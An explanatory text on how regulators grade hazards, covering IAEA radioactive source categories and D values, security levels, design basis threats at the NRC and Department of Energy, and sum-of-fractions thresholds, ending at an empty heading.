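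Topping's objection is strong against measuring exposure in every small firm but much weaker against a trial. Suppose researchers wanted to show that a properly installed control fails in fewer than 5% of workplaces. If they tested 60 randomly chosen workplaces and none failed, they could be about 95% confident of it:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testing all 48 entries in the matrix for groups A to D in this way would take 2,880 workplaces, which is probably too many. Testing four disputed entries first would take 240. Good candidates are small amounts of volatile solvent with general ventilation and kilograms of dusty powder with extraction, where some exposures in the German data exceeded the predicted range.

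The researchers should compare each result with the scheme's target and a current exposure limit, and return after a year to see whether the controls still work. HSE would need to change the matrix if exposure stayed too high even where the extraction captured the vapour. If it stayed too high only where the extraction was faulty, the money would be better spent on installation, maintenance and inspection.

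## Radioactive source categories and security levels, from 2000

In September 1987 two men took the radiation source out of a cancer treatment machine in an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, broke it open and sold it to a scrapyard. The source held caesium-137 in a soluble salt that glowed blue, and people shared the salt with relatives and neighbours. Four people died, and monitoring found contamination on 249. The clean-up produced about 3,500 cubic metres of waste.

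The nuclear material categories do not cover radioactive sources such as caesium, because nobody could make a nuclear explosive from them. Hospitals and factories use many of these sources, mostly sealed in small metal capsules, which people who find them may mistake for something valuable.

*Categorization of radiation sources* (IAEA, 2000) reviewed accidents with lost sources. Industrial radiography, which uses gamma rays to inspect welds, had caused the most. Treatment machines caused fewer accidents but a larger share of the deaths, because they contain more radioactivity. Many other accidents gave people only low doses but did expensive damage, typically when a foundry melted a source along with scrap metal. Some accidents happened even though the device carried the international radiation symbol, which people did not recognise as a warning.

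### Three schemes in five years

The scheme the IAEA published with this review had three categories. Specialists assigned each use of a source to a category by weighing its activity, physical form, portability, accident history and disposal options. They considered contamination as well as injury, and the likelihood and potential severity of an accident. The same document described how closely regulators should examine each category.

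This scheme covered only a few uses and gave no formula for new ones. The IAEA replaced it with five categories and a numerical ratio in *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003). It designed the categories to serve many purposes without depending on any one of them, and chose not to count economic and social damage.

In 2005 the IAEA reissued the scheme as a safety guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*. Safety guides are formal recommendations that reflect a consensus of member states. The IAEA kept the categories the same and added advice on national registers, imports and exports.

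| Use | Category in 2000 | Category since 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment machines that irradiate from outside the body; large irradiators | 1 | 1 |
| Industrial radiography | 1 | 2 |
| High dose rate brachytherapy (a source placed briefly in or near a tumour) | 2 | 2 |
| Well logging (instruments lowered into boreholes) | 2 | 3 |
| Fixed industrial gauges with high activity | 2 | 3 |
| Low dose rate brachytherapy | 2 | 4, or 5 for eye plaques and permanent implants |

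The 2005 guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, has lasted much longer than its predecessors. In 2024, the IAEA's publication page for the guide listed no successor.

### From an injury to a D value

The *D value* is the activity of a radionuclide above which an uncontrolled source could cause severe injury, meaning injury that is fatal or life-threatening or that permanently reduces a person's quality of life. The IAEA counts only *deterministic effects*, such as radiation burns and acute radiation sickness, which generally appear above a threshold dose, and excludes cancer, which becomes more likely as the dose rises but may never develop.

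The calculation starts from a dose that causes such an injury and works back to an activity:

activity = dose that causes the injury ÷ dose that each terabecquerel would give

| Scenario | Dose used |
|---|---|
| Somebody holds the bare source for an hour | 25 Gy to tissue 1 cm deep |
| Somebody carries it in a pocket for 10 hours | 25 Gy to tissue 2 cm deep |
| The source is too big to carry, and somebody stays 1 m away for 100 hours | 1 Gy to the bone marrow |
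| Fire, an explosion or human action disperses the contents, and people inhale them, swallow them or get them on their skin | Several limits, including 1 Gy to the bone marrow or 5 Gy to the thyroid in two days |

The D value is the lowest result from all the scenarios. The scenario for a source too big to carry uses a dose of 1 Gy in 100 hours, or 0.01 Gy per hour. Based on the dose rates in the section on transport, a bare caesium-137 source of about 0.2 TBq would give that dose rate. The D value for caesium-137 is 0.1 TBq, so a stricter scenario or assumption must have determined it.

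The IAEA considered using the A1 and A2 transport limits instead of D values, but rejected them as too specific to transport. The D value for caesium-137 is a twentieth of A1, even though the D value is based on a much larger dose. The transport calculation assumes a person stays near the source for only 30 minutes, whereas someone who finds a lost source may keep it for days.

### From the ratio to a category

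Dividing a source's activity by its D value gives a ratio, A/D, that can be compared across radionuclides. The descriptions of danger below come from the NRC, as quoted in the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021).

| Category | A/D | Danger from the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Probably fatal to be close to for a few minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
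| 3 | 1 to 10 | Could permanently injure someone who handles it for hours; death is possible but unlikely |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Very unlikely to injure anyone permanently |
| 5 | Below 0.01, down to the level exempt from regulation | Cannot cause permanent injury |

The boundary at 1 follows from the definition of D. The IAEA chose 10 because a source that strong could give a life-threatening dose in a relatively short time. It set the boundaries at 1,000 and 0.01 by judgement, drawing on operating experience and past accidents.

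The boundary at 1,000 was meant partly to separate very strong sources, such as *radioisotope thermoelectric generators*, from the much weaker ones used in brachytherapy. These generators turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity at remote sites. However, the IAEA's table gives a typical strontium-90 generator a ratio of 740 and a typical plutonium-238 generator a ratio of 170. The formula therefore puts both in Category 2, and the IAEA had to move them to Category 1 by a separate decision.

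The IAEA's 2019 security guide works through the example of a device with 56 TBq of cobalt-60, whose D value is 0.03 TBq:

56 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1,867, which is Category 1

Cobalt-60 loses half its activity about every 5.3 years. The source drops from Category 1 to Category 2 after just under five years, and after three half-lives 7 TBq remains and the ratio is 233. The regulator may use either the original or the current activity, but its regulations should make clear which. Lowering the category is reasonable because the source has become less dangerous. Decay can raise the category of irradiated nuclear fuel, however, because the fuel's radiation counts as protection and weakens over time.

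The caesium-137 source in Goiânia had an activity of about 51 TBq:

51 ÷ 0.1 = 510, which is Category 2

The source that caused one of the worst accidents of this kind would therefore fall below Category 1 based on its ratio alone. The IAEA's 2003 table gives a range of 19 to 56 TBq for caesium-137 treatment machines, so none of them would reach Category 1 by ratio either. The IAEA nonetheless assigns all such machines to Category 1.

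### When the use overrides the ratio

The IAEA reviewed the result for each use and changed some of them. The table gives examples from the 2003 edition.

| Source | Typical A/D | Category by ratio | Category assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium-90 generator | 740 | 2 | 1 |
| Caesium-137 treatment machine | 190 | 2 | 1 |
| Iridium-192 for high dose rate brachytherapy | 2.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Thulium-170 for industrial radiography | 0.28 | 4 | 2 |
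| Americium-beryllium for well logging | 12 | 2 | 3 |

The IAEA moved the generators up partly because they often stand unattended in remote places. It raised weak radiography sources because radiography has had a relatively large number of accidents. It also preferred to keep each use within one category where it could. This helps inspectors, who can often recognise a type of machine without knowing its exact activity.

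These reasons concern exposure potential as well as hazard. Accidents with stronger radiography sources do not make a weak thulium source more harmful. The IAEA also takes account of controls, such as the shielding built into a device and the level of supervision. A few cobalt-60 level gauges exceed a ratio of 10, but the IAEA kept all fixed level gauges in Category 3, partly because people generally have little access to the stronger ones. If somebody later removes such a gauge and leaves it in a scrapyard, that reason no longer applies, but the gauge is still labelled Category 3.

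The NRC avoids this problem by using only the ratio. As a result, high dose rate brachytherapy sources are typically Category 2 under the IAEA's scheme but Category 3 in the United States. A source like the one in Goiânia would be Category 1 under the IAEA's scheme and Category 2 under the NRC's.

The ratio is the better measure of hazard, but it ignores differences in how easily people lose a source or come into contact with it. The best solution is probably to record the ratio and the use separately and base the required controls on both. This would take little new work, because the IAEA's tables already show the category based on the ratio next to the assigned category.

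### Security levels A, B and C

The categories describe sources, and the IAEA's 2019 guide sets out *security levels* for protecting them. By default, the guide assigns Category 1 sources to level A, Category 2 to level B and Category 3 to level C. The general radiation safety rules normally provide enough security for Categories 4 and 5.

Each level has goals for detecting a theft, delaying it and responding to it.

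| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall protection against theft | High | Intermediate | Baseline |
| Detection of unauthorised access | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |
| Detection of removal | Immediate detection of any attempt, including by an insider | Detection of any attempt | Detection of the removal |
| Delay | Enough for a high level of protection | Enough for an intermediate level | Enough for a baseline level |
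| Response | Immediate, with enough resources to interrupt and prevent the removal | Begins immediately, to interrupt the removal | Appropriate action if a removal occurs |

The security management goals, such as checking that staff are trustworthy and keeping an inventory, are worded the same at all three levels, but the IAEA expects operators to meet them more rigorously at the higher levels.

Detection, delay and response have to work together. After an alarm, the barriers must hold for longer than it takes to check the cause and get responders to the scene. Otherwise, even an excellent alarm will not bring responders in time to stop a theft. For the same reason, the IAEA wants intruders to be detected before they reach a barrier, since the time they spend getting past it unnoticed does not help the responders.

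The goals for delay are nearly circular, because they define enough delay as whatever gives the required level of protection. The IAEA does not specify a delay in minutes. The delay needed depends on how far away the responders are and on the adversary the state has in mind, so a regulator must specify both before anyone can test a site against the goal.

The security levels focus on theft. The IAEA expects the same measures to provide some protection against sabotage, but advises regulators to require more where they know of a specific threat.

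### Departing from the default

A regulator may change the security level for a whole type of source or for a single site. It may also let operators propose changes, subject to its approval.

| Circumstance | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Portable devices that travel between work sites | Additional or alternative measures, because fixed barriers may be impractical |
| A hospital in a densely populated city | Higher level |
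| A higher threat | Higher level, or temporary extra measures |
| Medical radionuclides that decay within days | Lower level, or only the general safety rules |
| Waste locked in a solid block such as concrete | Lower level |

These adjustments mostly leave the category unchanged, as a two-axis scheme should. If a city hospital moves from level B to level A, its records can still show a Category 2 source, and the regulator can explain the stricter protection by the location. A state may also categorise sources differently for security purposes, for example by considering other routes of exposure. This is more flexible but makes categories harder to compare between countries.

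In practice the default rule links the two scales, so a disagreement about a source's category becomes a disagreement about guards and alarms. Other fixed tables have the same effect. A caesium-137 blood irradiator with 37 TBq, for example, has a ratio of 370. It is Category 2 and needs level B if the regulator goes by the ratio, but Category 1 and needs level A if the regulator goes by its use.

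The IAEA considered the mobility of sources when it assigned uses to categories, and it lists portability again as a reason to adjust the security level. A regulator who is unaware of this overlap could raise the protection of a radiography source twice for the same reason. For well logging, the two steps go in opposite directions. The IAEA puts these sources in Category 3, although the typical ratio of 12 for americium-beryllium sources would have led directly to level B, and then suggests that a regulator might assign some of them to level B anyway.

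Sometimes the ratio itself is misleading. The IAEA calculates a ratio of nearly 30 for the uranium-235 in a fresh power-reactor fuel assembly, which would put the assembly in Category 2. But the D value for uranium-235 comes from a limit meant to prevent a nuclear chain reaction, which the IAEA says cannot happen with the uranium as arranged in the fuel. Without that limit, the ratio would effectively be zero. A regulator needs to know which danger a D value represents before basing a security level on it.

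Separating source categories from security levels has been useful. States can use the same categories to decide which sources to register, which to label and which require notice before export. The IAEA's 2004 *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources*, for example, covers Categories 1 to 3 but recommends national registers and export notices only for Categories 1 and 2. The separation also allowed the IAEA to revise its security guide in 2019 without recalculating any D values.

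### The missing cost of contamination

Most of the people affected in Goiânia did not suffer severe radiation injuries, but the city still needed a large clean-up. D values are based only on such injuries, so a source that could make a neighbourhood unusable without giving anyone a dangerous dose can be placed in a low category.

The IAEA left economic and social damage out of its categorization because in 2005 it had no agreed way to measure and compare such damage between countries, and because clean-up costs vary from state to state. Radiation injures people in the same way everywhere, so D values suit an international scale. The IAEA also left out cancer, arguing that stronger sources generally carry a higher cancer risk anyway and that severe injuries would probably overshadow that risk in the short term.

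The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine challenged these omissions in a 2021 study for the part of the Department of Energy that promotes alternatives to radioactive sources. They pointed out that the IAEA's argument about cancer holds for people close to a source but leaves out the larger number who might receive low doses from dispersed material. On cost, they cited the Fukushima nuclear accident and US government models of a deliberate release, which put the damage at billions of dollars whether the source was Category 1 or Category 3.

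If that is right, the categories are a poor guide to economic harm, because a Category 1 source has more than 100 times the ratio of a Category 3 source. But "billions" covers a wide range, so the damage could differ greatly between the two categories. Such estimates also depend on how clean the area must be before people may return. The National Academies did not compare the risks of individual radionuclides, because they had not examined how easily each one disperses or how well sites protect their sources.

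The National Academies study found that a system based solely on severe injuries "may provide an inadequate level of protection". It recommended that the IAEA, the NRC and others consider reframing the categories to include cancer and economic and social effects, then revise their security and tracking rules to match. The National Academies' press release, *Use of Radioactive Materials in Commercial Applications Has Increased by 30 Percent* (2021), went further, stating that the NRC's system "fails to adequately protect society" and needs an overhaul. The evidence better supports the study's more cautious wording.

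At a briefing in June 2020, before the committee issued its recommendations, IAEA representatives told it that the agency had no current plan to re-evaluate its categories.

The IAEA's concern that costs vary between countries is a good reason to leave them out of the D value. If they were included, a source's category could change when it crossed a border or when house prices rose. But the concern doesn't justify leaving contamination out of the scheme altogether. The IAEA could add a separate grade based on the area that a source would contaminate above a fixed level in a standard scenario, much as the Q system uses a standard accident. Each state could then work out its own costs. The security level could follow the more serious of the two grades, just as the most serious warning determines a chemical's hazard group in COSHH Essentials.

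Some Category 3 sources would then probably need stronger protection, and their owners would have to pay for it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is, which neither grade measures.

Tracking is an easier case. The NRC has tracked Category 1 and 2 sources in a national database since 2008, and the National Academies recommended gradually adding Category 3. The United States has about 80,000 sources in Categories 1 and 2, and the NRC estimated around 2008 that it had about 5,200 in Category 3. On those figures, the database would grow by less than 7%. The burden on owners could grow by more, because about 90% of the sources in Categories 1 and 2 are cobalt-60, mostly used to sterilise medical devices in large irradiators that each hold many sources. Still, reporting who has a source costs much less than guarding it, and a regulator could require reporting without waiting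 for agreement on the price of contamination.

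## The design basis threat between category and protection, 1970s to 2026

The security goals for radioactive sources call for barriers that delay a thief until responders arrive, but how long a barrier holds depends on who is attacking it. The nuclear material categories do not specify the attacker either. A site with 2 kg of plutonium needs the strictest protection because the material is in Category I, but the category does not specify whether to prepare for a dishonest employee or a trained armed group.

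A *design basis threat* (DBT) is an official description of the adversary that a protection system must be able to defeat, including the number of attackers, their skills and equipment, and any help from an insider. Engineers do something similar when they choose the largest flood a dam must withstand, even though a larger one is possible.

### From an American rule to international advice

The NRC issued its first DBT for nuclear power plants in the late 1970s. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the NRC had revised it only twice by then. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 2001 attacks, it increased the number of attackers and expanded the list of weapons they might have.

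In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise the DBT again, this time through a public rulemaking. The changes listed by the Congressional Research Service (2006) include attackers who are willing to die, a wider range of vehicles and a more flexible view of the insider. The NRC issued the final rule in March 2007. The published text describes the adversary only in general terms, and plants receive the details in confidence.

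The IAEA's circular on physical protection adopted the DBT in its 1999 revision. Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2012), a set of course slides, explains that the 2011 revision calls for a DBT only for Category I material and for sites where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences. Otherwise, a state may use a general threat assessment. The category therefore helps determine whether a site needs a DBT, which then sets how effective the protection must be.

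### How a state chooses its adversary

The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) gives the current international advice. The table summarises the process for a performance rule, under which the operator designs its own protection.

| Step | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Intelligence agencies, police, the regulator and others | A confidential account of all credible adversaries |
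| Choice of adversary | The government body that the state puts in charge | The DBT |
| Division of responsibility | The state | A level of threat above which the state leads the defence |
| Design | The operator | A security plan for the regulator to approve |
| Evaluation | The regulator and the operator | Evidence from analysis and exercises that the plan works |

For less dangerous material, a state can write a *representative threat statement*, a less detailed description that the regulator uses to draw up prescriptive rules.

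To turn the threat assessment into a DBT, officials first screen out adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm or would not want to. The IAEA warns against excluding adversaries on the ground that a site's existing security would stop them. If officials did this, the operator could later remove that security, because nothing in the DBT would require it. This is the same circularity as in the example of the enclosed vat of solvent.

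Officials then group the remaining adversaries into types and describe each type. Each description should combine features that could occur together, not collect the worst features of every known group. Officials may also tailor a description to a particular site, for example because of its location or a local threat.

Between these steps, officials adjust the description for policy reasons. They usually assume a stronger adversary when they want to be cautious or to reassure the public and neighbouring states, and may assume a weaker one after weighing costs against benefits. This adjustment is the most disputed part of the method because it means the DBT is no longer purely a description of the threat.

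### What the operator does not have to defeat

A private company cannot be expected to fight an army, so each state has to decide where the operator's responsibility ends. The DBT should describe the adversaries that fall within the operator's responsibility. The state has the main responsibility for more capable adversaries, although the operator may still have to help limit the damage.

The NRC drew part of this line in 1967, before it had a DBT, by exempting plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Its officials told GAO that the rule was meant for a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. When the agency revised the DBT in 2003, it did not use this exemption to exclude terrorist groups such as al Qaeda. It argued instead that a private guard force cannot reasonably defend against some threats, such as attacks from the air. Plants still had to prepare to limit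 the consequences of such attacks.

This division makes sense only if somebody is ready to deal with threats beyond the design basis. The NRC's exercises do not directly test the police or other outside agencies, so a plant can pass every one even if the state's share of the defence is largely untested. The Department of Homeland Security was reviewing security "outside the fence", but by December 2005 it had completed only 14 reviews, and the country had 65 nuclear plant sites.

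### Effectiveness, consequence and risk

Once a state has chosen an adversary, the operator and regulator work out credible scenarios and estimate how well the site's protection would cope. Security engineers usually express the resulting risk as a product:

risk = likelihood of an attack × (1 − effectiveness) × consequence

*Effectiveness* is the probability that the protection defeats the attack. The likelihood of an attack is the hardest term to estimate because attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to give a useful frequency. A DBT avoids this problem by assuming the attack happens, much as the Q system for transport packages assumes the package has failed. The judgement then depends on effectiveness and consequence.

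Suppose a fuel store and a research laboratory each have an 80% chance of defeating the chosen adversary, but a successful attack on the store would do ten times as much harm. If the harm at the laboratory counts as 1, the remaining risk is 0.2 at the laboratory and 2 at the store. To match the laboratory's risk, the store would need a 98% chance of defeating the adversary. This is a numerical example of the graded approach, since both sites face the same adversary but the store has to meet a stricter standard because its failure would do more harm.

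Effectiveness is itself a product:

effectiveness = chance of reaching the attackers in time × chance of then stopping them

If both are 90%, effectiveness is 81%. The formula is simple, but its inputs come from equipment tests, simulations and expert judgement. The result applies only to the adversary in the DBT, so a site that is 98% effective against that adversary might do much worse against a slightly larger group.

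### What exercises have found

The NRC checks these estimates with force-on-force inspections. Mock attackers try to reach equipment whose loss could cause a release of radiation, and must stay within the numbers, weapons and methods in the DBT. In 2006 a typical inspection had three exercises over three days. After 2001 the NRC began inspecting each site every three years instead of every eight, and introduced laser equipment to simulate weapons more realistically.

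By November 2005 the NRC had inspected 20 of the 65 sites under the new programme. It reported that the sites had generally performed well, but GAO thought it was too early to conclude that every site could defeat the DBT. GAO staff watched three inspections at two sites. In one, they judged the plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". They also saw a lapse that may have given guards advance knowledge of a mock attack.

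Later public results look better. POWER's *security force*, a page from a trade magazine, reports one failure in 23 exercises in 2014. Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024) lists 184 security inspections in 2023, 18 of them force-on-force.

One failure in 23 exercises is about 4%, but with so small a sample the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, even if the exercises were independent and random. They are not independent, because several usually take place at the same plant. The result is encouraging for a test against professional attackers, but it does not show that failure is rare.

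The exercises also can't show whether the NRC chose the right adversary, because the mock attackers are limited to the DBT. By 2006 the agency had approved an optional harder exercise for plants that clearly won their first two. The harder exercise could show how much margin the best plants have, but it would be more useful to know how the weaker plants would do, and they aren't eligible.

### The Y-12 intrusion

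In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on it and waited to be arrested. They did not get inside, but the site was supposed to stop a far more dangerous group.

The Department of Energy's Inspector General found that guards had responded poorly to alarms, that important security equipment was out of order and that the site had relied too heavily on temporary substitutes for it. Staff had become used to frequent false alarms, and federal overseers had missed the warning signs.

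A month earlier, the Sandia National Laboratories course had taught officials in Malaysia that "An alarm without assessment is not detection." Under the formula for effectiveness, a guard force that would win 95% of its fights but learns of only 30% of attacks in time is less than 29% effective. More guards or better weapons would hardly help, because even winning every fight would raise effectiveness only to 30%.

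A stronger DBT would not have fixed the problem at Y-12, because the fault was in the controls, not in the choice of adversary. The field tests of control banding similarly found extraction hoods that were present but not working. An assessment of protection needs to record how the equipment performs now as well as how it is designed to perform.

### When cost shapes the threat

The most serious criticism of the DBT is that the companies that would have to pay for protection can influence how the adversary is described. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, said security improvements after September 2001 had cost more than $1.2 billion by 2006. That is about $18 million per site, so companies had good reason to care what the DBT included.

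GAO found that the NRC had revised the DBT through a generally logical process, but that the staff who assessed the threat also collected the industry's comments on their draft. The industry objected to including some weapons, arguing that defending against them would be too expensive or was the government's responsibility. The staff then dropped certain weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence and to what defences were reasonable, not to the objections. GAO thought the process made it look as though the industry's views had decided the changes, though it did not claim to have proved that they had.

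The NRC's commissioners then removed two more weapons that their staff believed attackers could plausibly use. They based the decision on what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to face, but had no explicit criteria for judging that. The auditors recommended that the NRC write such criteria and have a different office collect the industry's comments.

In its reply, the NRC (2006) denied that its decisions were arbitrary. It argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement, and that the commissioners already explained their decisions in their voting records. It had consulted the industry while still drafting the DBT because of the urgency after September 2001, and had since returned to drafting first and consulting afterwards.

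The return to the normal order answers the complaint about consultation well, but the reply on criteria is weaker. The auditors wanted the NRC to state which factors it considers and how it weighs them, which would still leave room for judgement. A private record of votes is also of little use to readers outside the agency.

Cost is a legitimate reason to limit what a company must do. But if regulators remove a weapon from the DBT because it is expensive to counter, it looks as though the adversary doesn't have it, when regulators only decided that the plant need not defend against it. It would be better to keep the weapon in the description of the threat and state separately who is responsible for countering it and what risk remains. The IAEA's process allows this, because the threat assessment remains a separate document and the state has to plan for threats beyond the DBT.

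Two regulators can also choose different adversaries for the same material. POGO's *GAO Report*, a statement from a watchdog group, concerns two commercial sites that made fuel for the US Navy and were authorised to hold a combined 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The group's director claimed that they were protecting it against about half as many attackers as Department of Energy sites with the same material. Location or layout could justify some difference, but one that large needs an explanation based on the threat. The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat Helps Strengthen Physical Protection Systems* claims that a design basis threat gives a country a consistent basis for its requirements, but it cannot do so if each agency chooses its own adversary.

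### Secrecy and age

Outsiders cannot check most of this because the NRC keeps the detailed DBT, the plants' security plans and detailed exercise results confidential, as they could help an attacker. GAO noted that this secrecy made it hard for the NRC to calm public concern about whether the DBT was strong enough.

Independent review is possible despite the secrecy. The auditors had access to the confidential material and wrote classified and public versions of their report. The NRC also publishes a yearly *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, but it combines the results for all sites, so people who live near a plant can't tell from it how their own plant did. Publishing the criteria for choosing an adversary would reveal much less than publishing a description of the adversary, and would let outsiders judge at least part of the reasoning.

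Another objection is that a fixed description goes out of date. The NRC reviewed the threat twice a year, yet nearly nine years passed between its revisions of August 1994 and April 2003. Changes also take time to reach the sites. Plants had until 29 October 2004, more than three years after the September 2001 attacks, to put their new security plans into effect. The NRC expected to finish the first round of exercises in 2007. It ordered other security improvements in the meantime.

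The IAEA suggests reviewing the DBT every 12 to 18 months, and again after a major event or a change in the material a site holds. States can also agree in advance on additional measures for periods of higher threat, so operators do not have to wait for a new DBT. Designing a new facility against a stronger adversary from the start may be cheaper than rebuilding its defences later.

These remedies are sensible, but some stability is useful too, because an operator can't redesign a building every time an intelligence report changes. Temporary measures are suitable for a sudden warning, while a revised DBT is better for a lasting change. But temporary measures can become permanent because nobody wants to reopen the DBT, as happened with the NRC's temporary exemption for research reactors.

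### Order 470.7 and site-specific threats

The Department of Energy has its own DBT. In August 2026, its Order 470.7 relaxed the rules on inventories and reduced the number of sites that have to base their plans on the DBT. The order replaced eight earlier security orders, which covered planning, guard forces, physical protection, information security and the control of nuclear material. The department says it aims to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with strategies that respond to changing threats and control costs.

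The order treats two parts of the department differently.

| | NNSA sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The department's DBT | Threat results specific to the site |
| Description of the adversary | In the DBT order | Developed for the site from those results |
| Limits on acceptable risk | Not set out in the new order | Developed for the site, to suit its mission and protection needs |

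The NNSA, which runs the nuclear weapons sites, uses the DBT as a baseline that its sites can add to. Everywhere else, the responsible organisations must describe their own adversary's numbers, capabilities, equipment and tactics. They must also choose a method of analysis, set limits on the risk they will accept and name the people who may accept it.

There is a good case for this. The department's other sites include laboratories that hold little or no weapons-usable material, and they would waste money preparing for the kind of attack a weapons factory might face. The IAEA also accepts different DBTs for different facilities. A site-specific description of an adversary, approved by the government, is effectively a DBT even if it isn't called one.

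But the order largely lets each site choose its own standard. In 2020 the department had been moving in the opposite direction. Hojnacke (2021), in *Office of Security Policy Update*, reported that a revision of the DBT order had introduced some department-wide thresholds. An earlier Department of Energy order, *Safeguards and Security Planning*, also required anyone accepting a security risk to do so under the authorities defined in the DBT order. A site outside the NNSA that holds Category I material may now plan for a weaker adversary than an NNSA site with the same material.

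The federal security official who approves a site's plan, and who accepts its risks or passes them to a higher level, now also approves its threat results. The official's powers were already too concentrated, and now include a say over which adversary is assumed. Someone under pressure to cut costs could assume a weaker adversary, which would make the same guards appear more effective.

The department partly guards against this by having its central security office review site plans for consistency with the applicable requirements. An approved plan has the force of a department order, and contractors who violate it may face civil penalties. But the order is unclear about who writes the description of the adversary. One clause has the organisations write it themselves, while another has the department provide it to each site. The department should resolve this by giving the job to someone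 who does not pay for the guards.

The DBT order remains in force. Fermilab, a physics laboratory outside the NNSA, added Order 470.7 to its contract on 18 August 2026, but the contract still included the DBT order, so the two approaches may overlap for a while.

### Changes at the NRC in 2025 and 2026

Order 470.7 does not apply to commercial plants, but the NRC is also under pressure to reduce its requirements. In May 2025 the president ordered it to revise its reactor security rules and its Reactor Oversight Process, the system it uses to inspect and grade plants. According to the NRC, the revision of the oversight process should "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". In July 2025 the agency sent Congress a list of ways to make inspections more efficient. Since 2024 it has also been reassessing how it rates the seriousness of security problems found in routine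 inspections.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* argues that the NRC has almost completely undone the improvements it made after the 2001 attacks. The group blames ten years of industry pressure followed by directives from the Trump administration. Its assessment is not neutral, because it has opposed industry proposals to weaken reactor security since at least 2003. But it has followed the subject longer than most.

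Some reductions could be harmless, such as dropping required paperwork that has never revealed a weakness. Reducing exercises is different, because they are the only direct test of whether a plant's guards can defeat the adversary in the DBT. The NRC still reported on force-on-force inspections in its account of 2025. If the agency makes them less frequent or less demanding, a low number of failures will be weaker evidence of good security, because less testing also finds fewer problems.

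## Adding up items that each fall below a threshold, 1970s to 2026

A caesium-137 source of 0.15 TBq is in Category 3 because its activity is 1.5 times the D value, the level above which an uncontrolled source could cause severe injury. Nine such sources in one storeroom total 1.35 TBq. A single source of that activity would be in Category 2 and need better protection, but a rule that grades each source separately leaves the storeroom in Category 3.

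Any threshold that applies to one item at a time has this gap. It also rewards people for staying just below the line, for instance by buying several small sources instead of one large one. Regulators in several fields deal with it by using the *sum of fractions*, which divides each quantity by its own threshold and adds the results:

total = (quantity 1 ÷ threshold 1) + (quantity 2 ÷ threshold 2) + …

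Dividing the amount of each item by that item's own limit gives fractions that can be added even when the items are unlike. In most versions, a total of 1 or more crosses the threshold.

### Versions of the sum

| Rule | Quantity | Threshold | What counts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits for workplace air | Concentration of each contaminant | Its exposure limit | The air a worker breathes in an eight-hour shift |
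| GHS rule for acute poisoning | Each ingredient's share of the product | Based on the dose that poisons | One product |
| Seveso III, the EU law on major industrial accidents | Tonnes of each substance | Its qualifying quantity | One operator's whole site |
| Transport packages | Activity of each radionuclide | Its A1 or A2 limit | One package |
| Radioactive sources | Activity of each radionuclide | Its D value | Sources close to each other |

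OSHA has used the sum for workplace air since the 1970s. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the total for a mixture "shall not exceed unity", so exactly 1 is still legal. OSHA gives an example with three substances:

500 ÷ 1,000 + 45 ÷ 200 + 40 ÷ 200 = 0.925

This exposure is acceptable. If the second concentration rose from 45 to 65 ppm, however, the total would be 1.025 and the employer would be breaking the law, even though each substance would be at half its limit or less. CustomsMobile, a website that reposts US regulations, showed the same formula in July 2026.

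The GHS uses a version of the sum to decide how poisonous a mixture is:

100 ÷ lethal dose of the mixture = sum of (percentage of each ingredient ÷ its lethal dose)

Suppose 20% of a product is an ingredient with an estimated lethal dose of 100 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the rest is harmless. The product's lethal dose is 500 mg/kg, and its label must carry the warning "harmful if swallowed". If a second, equally toxic ingredient makes up another 20%, the product's lethal dose falls to 250 mg/kg and the warning becomes "toxic if swallowed". In COSHH Essentials, this moves the product from hazard group B to C.

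For cancer, genetic damage and harm to reproduction, the GHS generally applies a cut-off to each ingredient separately and does not add their concentrations together. The cut-off for a known carcinogen is 0.1%, so a product with ten different carcinogens at 0.09% each would need no cancer warning, even though it would contain 0.9% carcinogens in total.

Seveso III has a lower and an upper threshold for each substance, and sites above the upper one have more duties. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (lower threshold 10 tonnes) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (lower threshold 50 tonnes) has a total of 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the law applies even though neither substance would trigger it alone. The operator calculates separate totals for health hazards, for fire and explosion, and for harm to the environment, so a toxic gas at 0.6 of its threshold is not added to a flammable liquid at 0.6.

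A transport package can contain material subject to both kinds of limit. One terabecquerel of caesium-137 in a special form capsule is half of A1, and 0.3 TBq of loose caesium powder is half of the 2018 A2 value. These fractions add up to 1, the maximum for a Type A package. But the sum is calculated separately for each package, so a lorry may carry several Type A packages whose combined contents exceed the limit for one. The rules limit the combined radiation level of packages on a vehicle, which protects people nearby in normal transport but does not directly limit how much a crash could release.

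The NRC's formula quantity for nuclear material is also a sum of fractions, written in a different form. Its Category I thresholds are equivalent to 5 kg of uranium-235 or 2 kg of plutonium, and the formula multiplies plutonium by the ratio of the two, 2.5.

### When the most hazardous component decides

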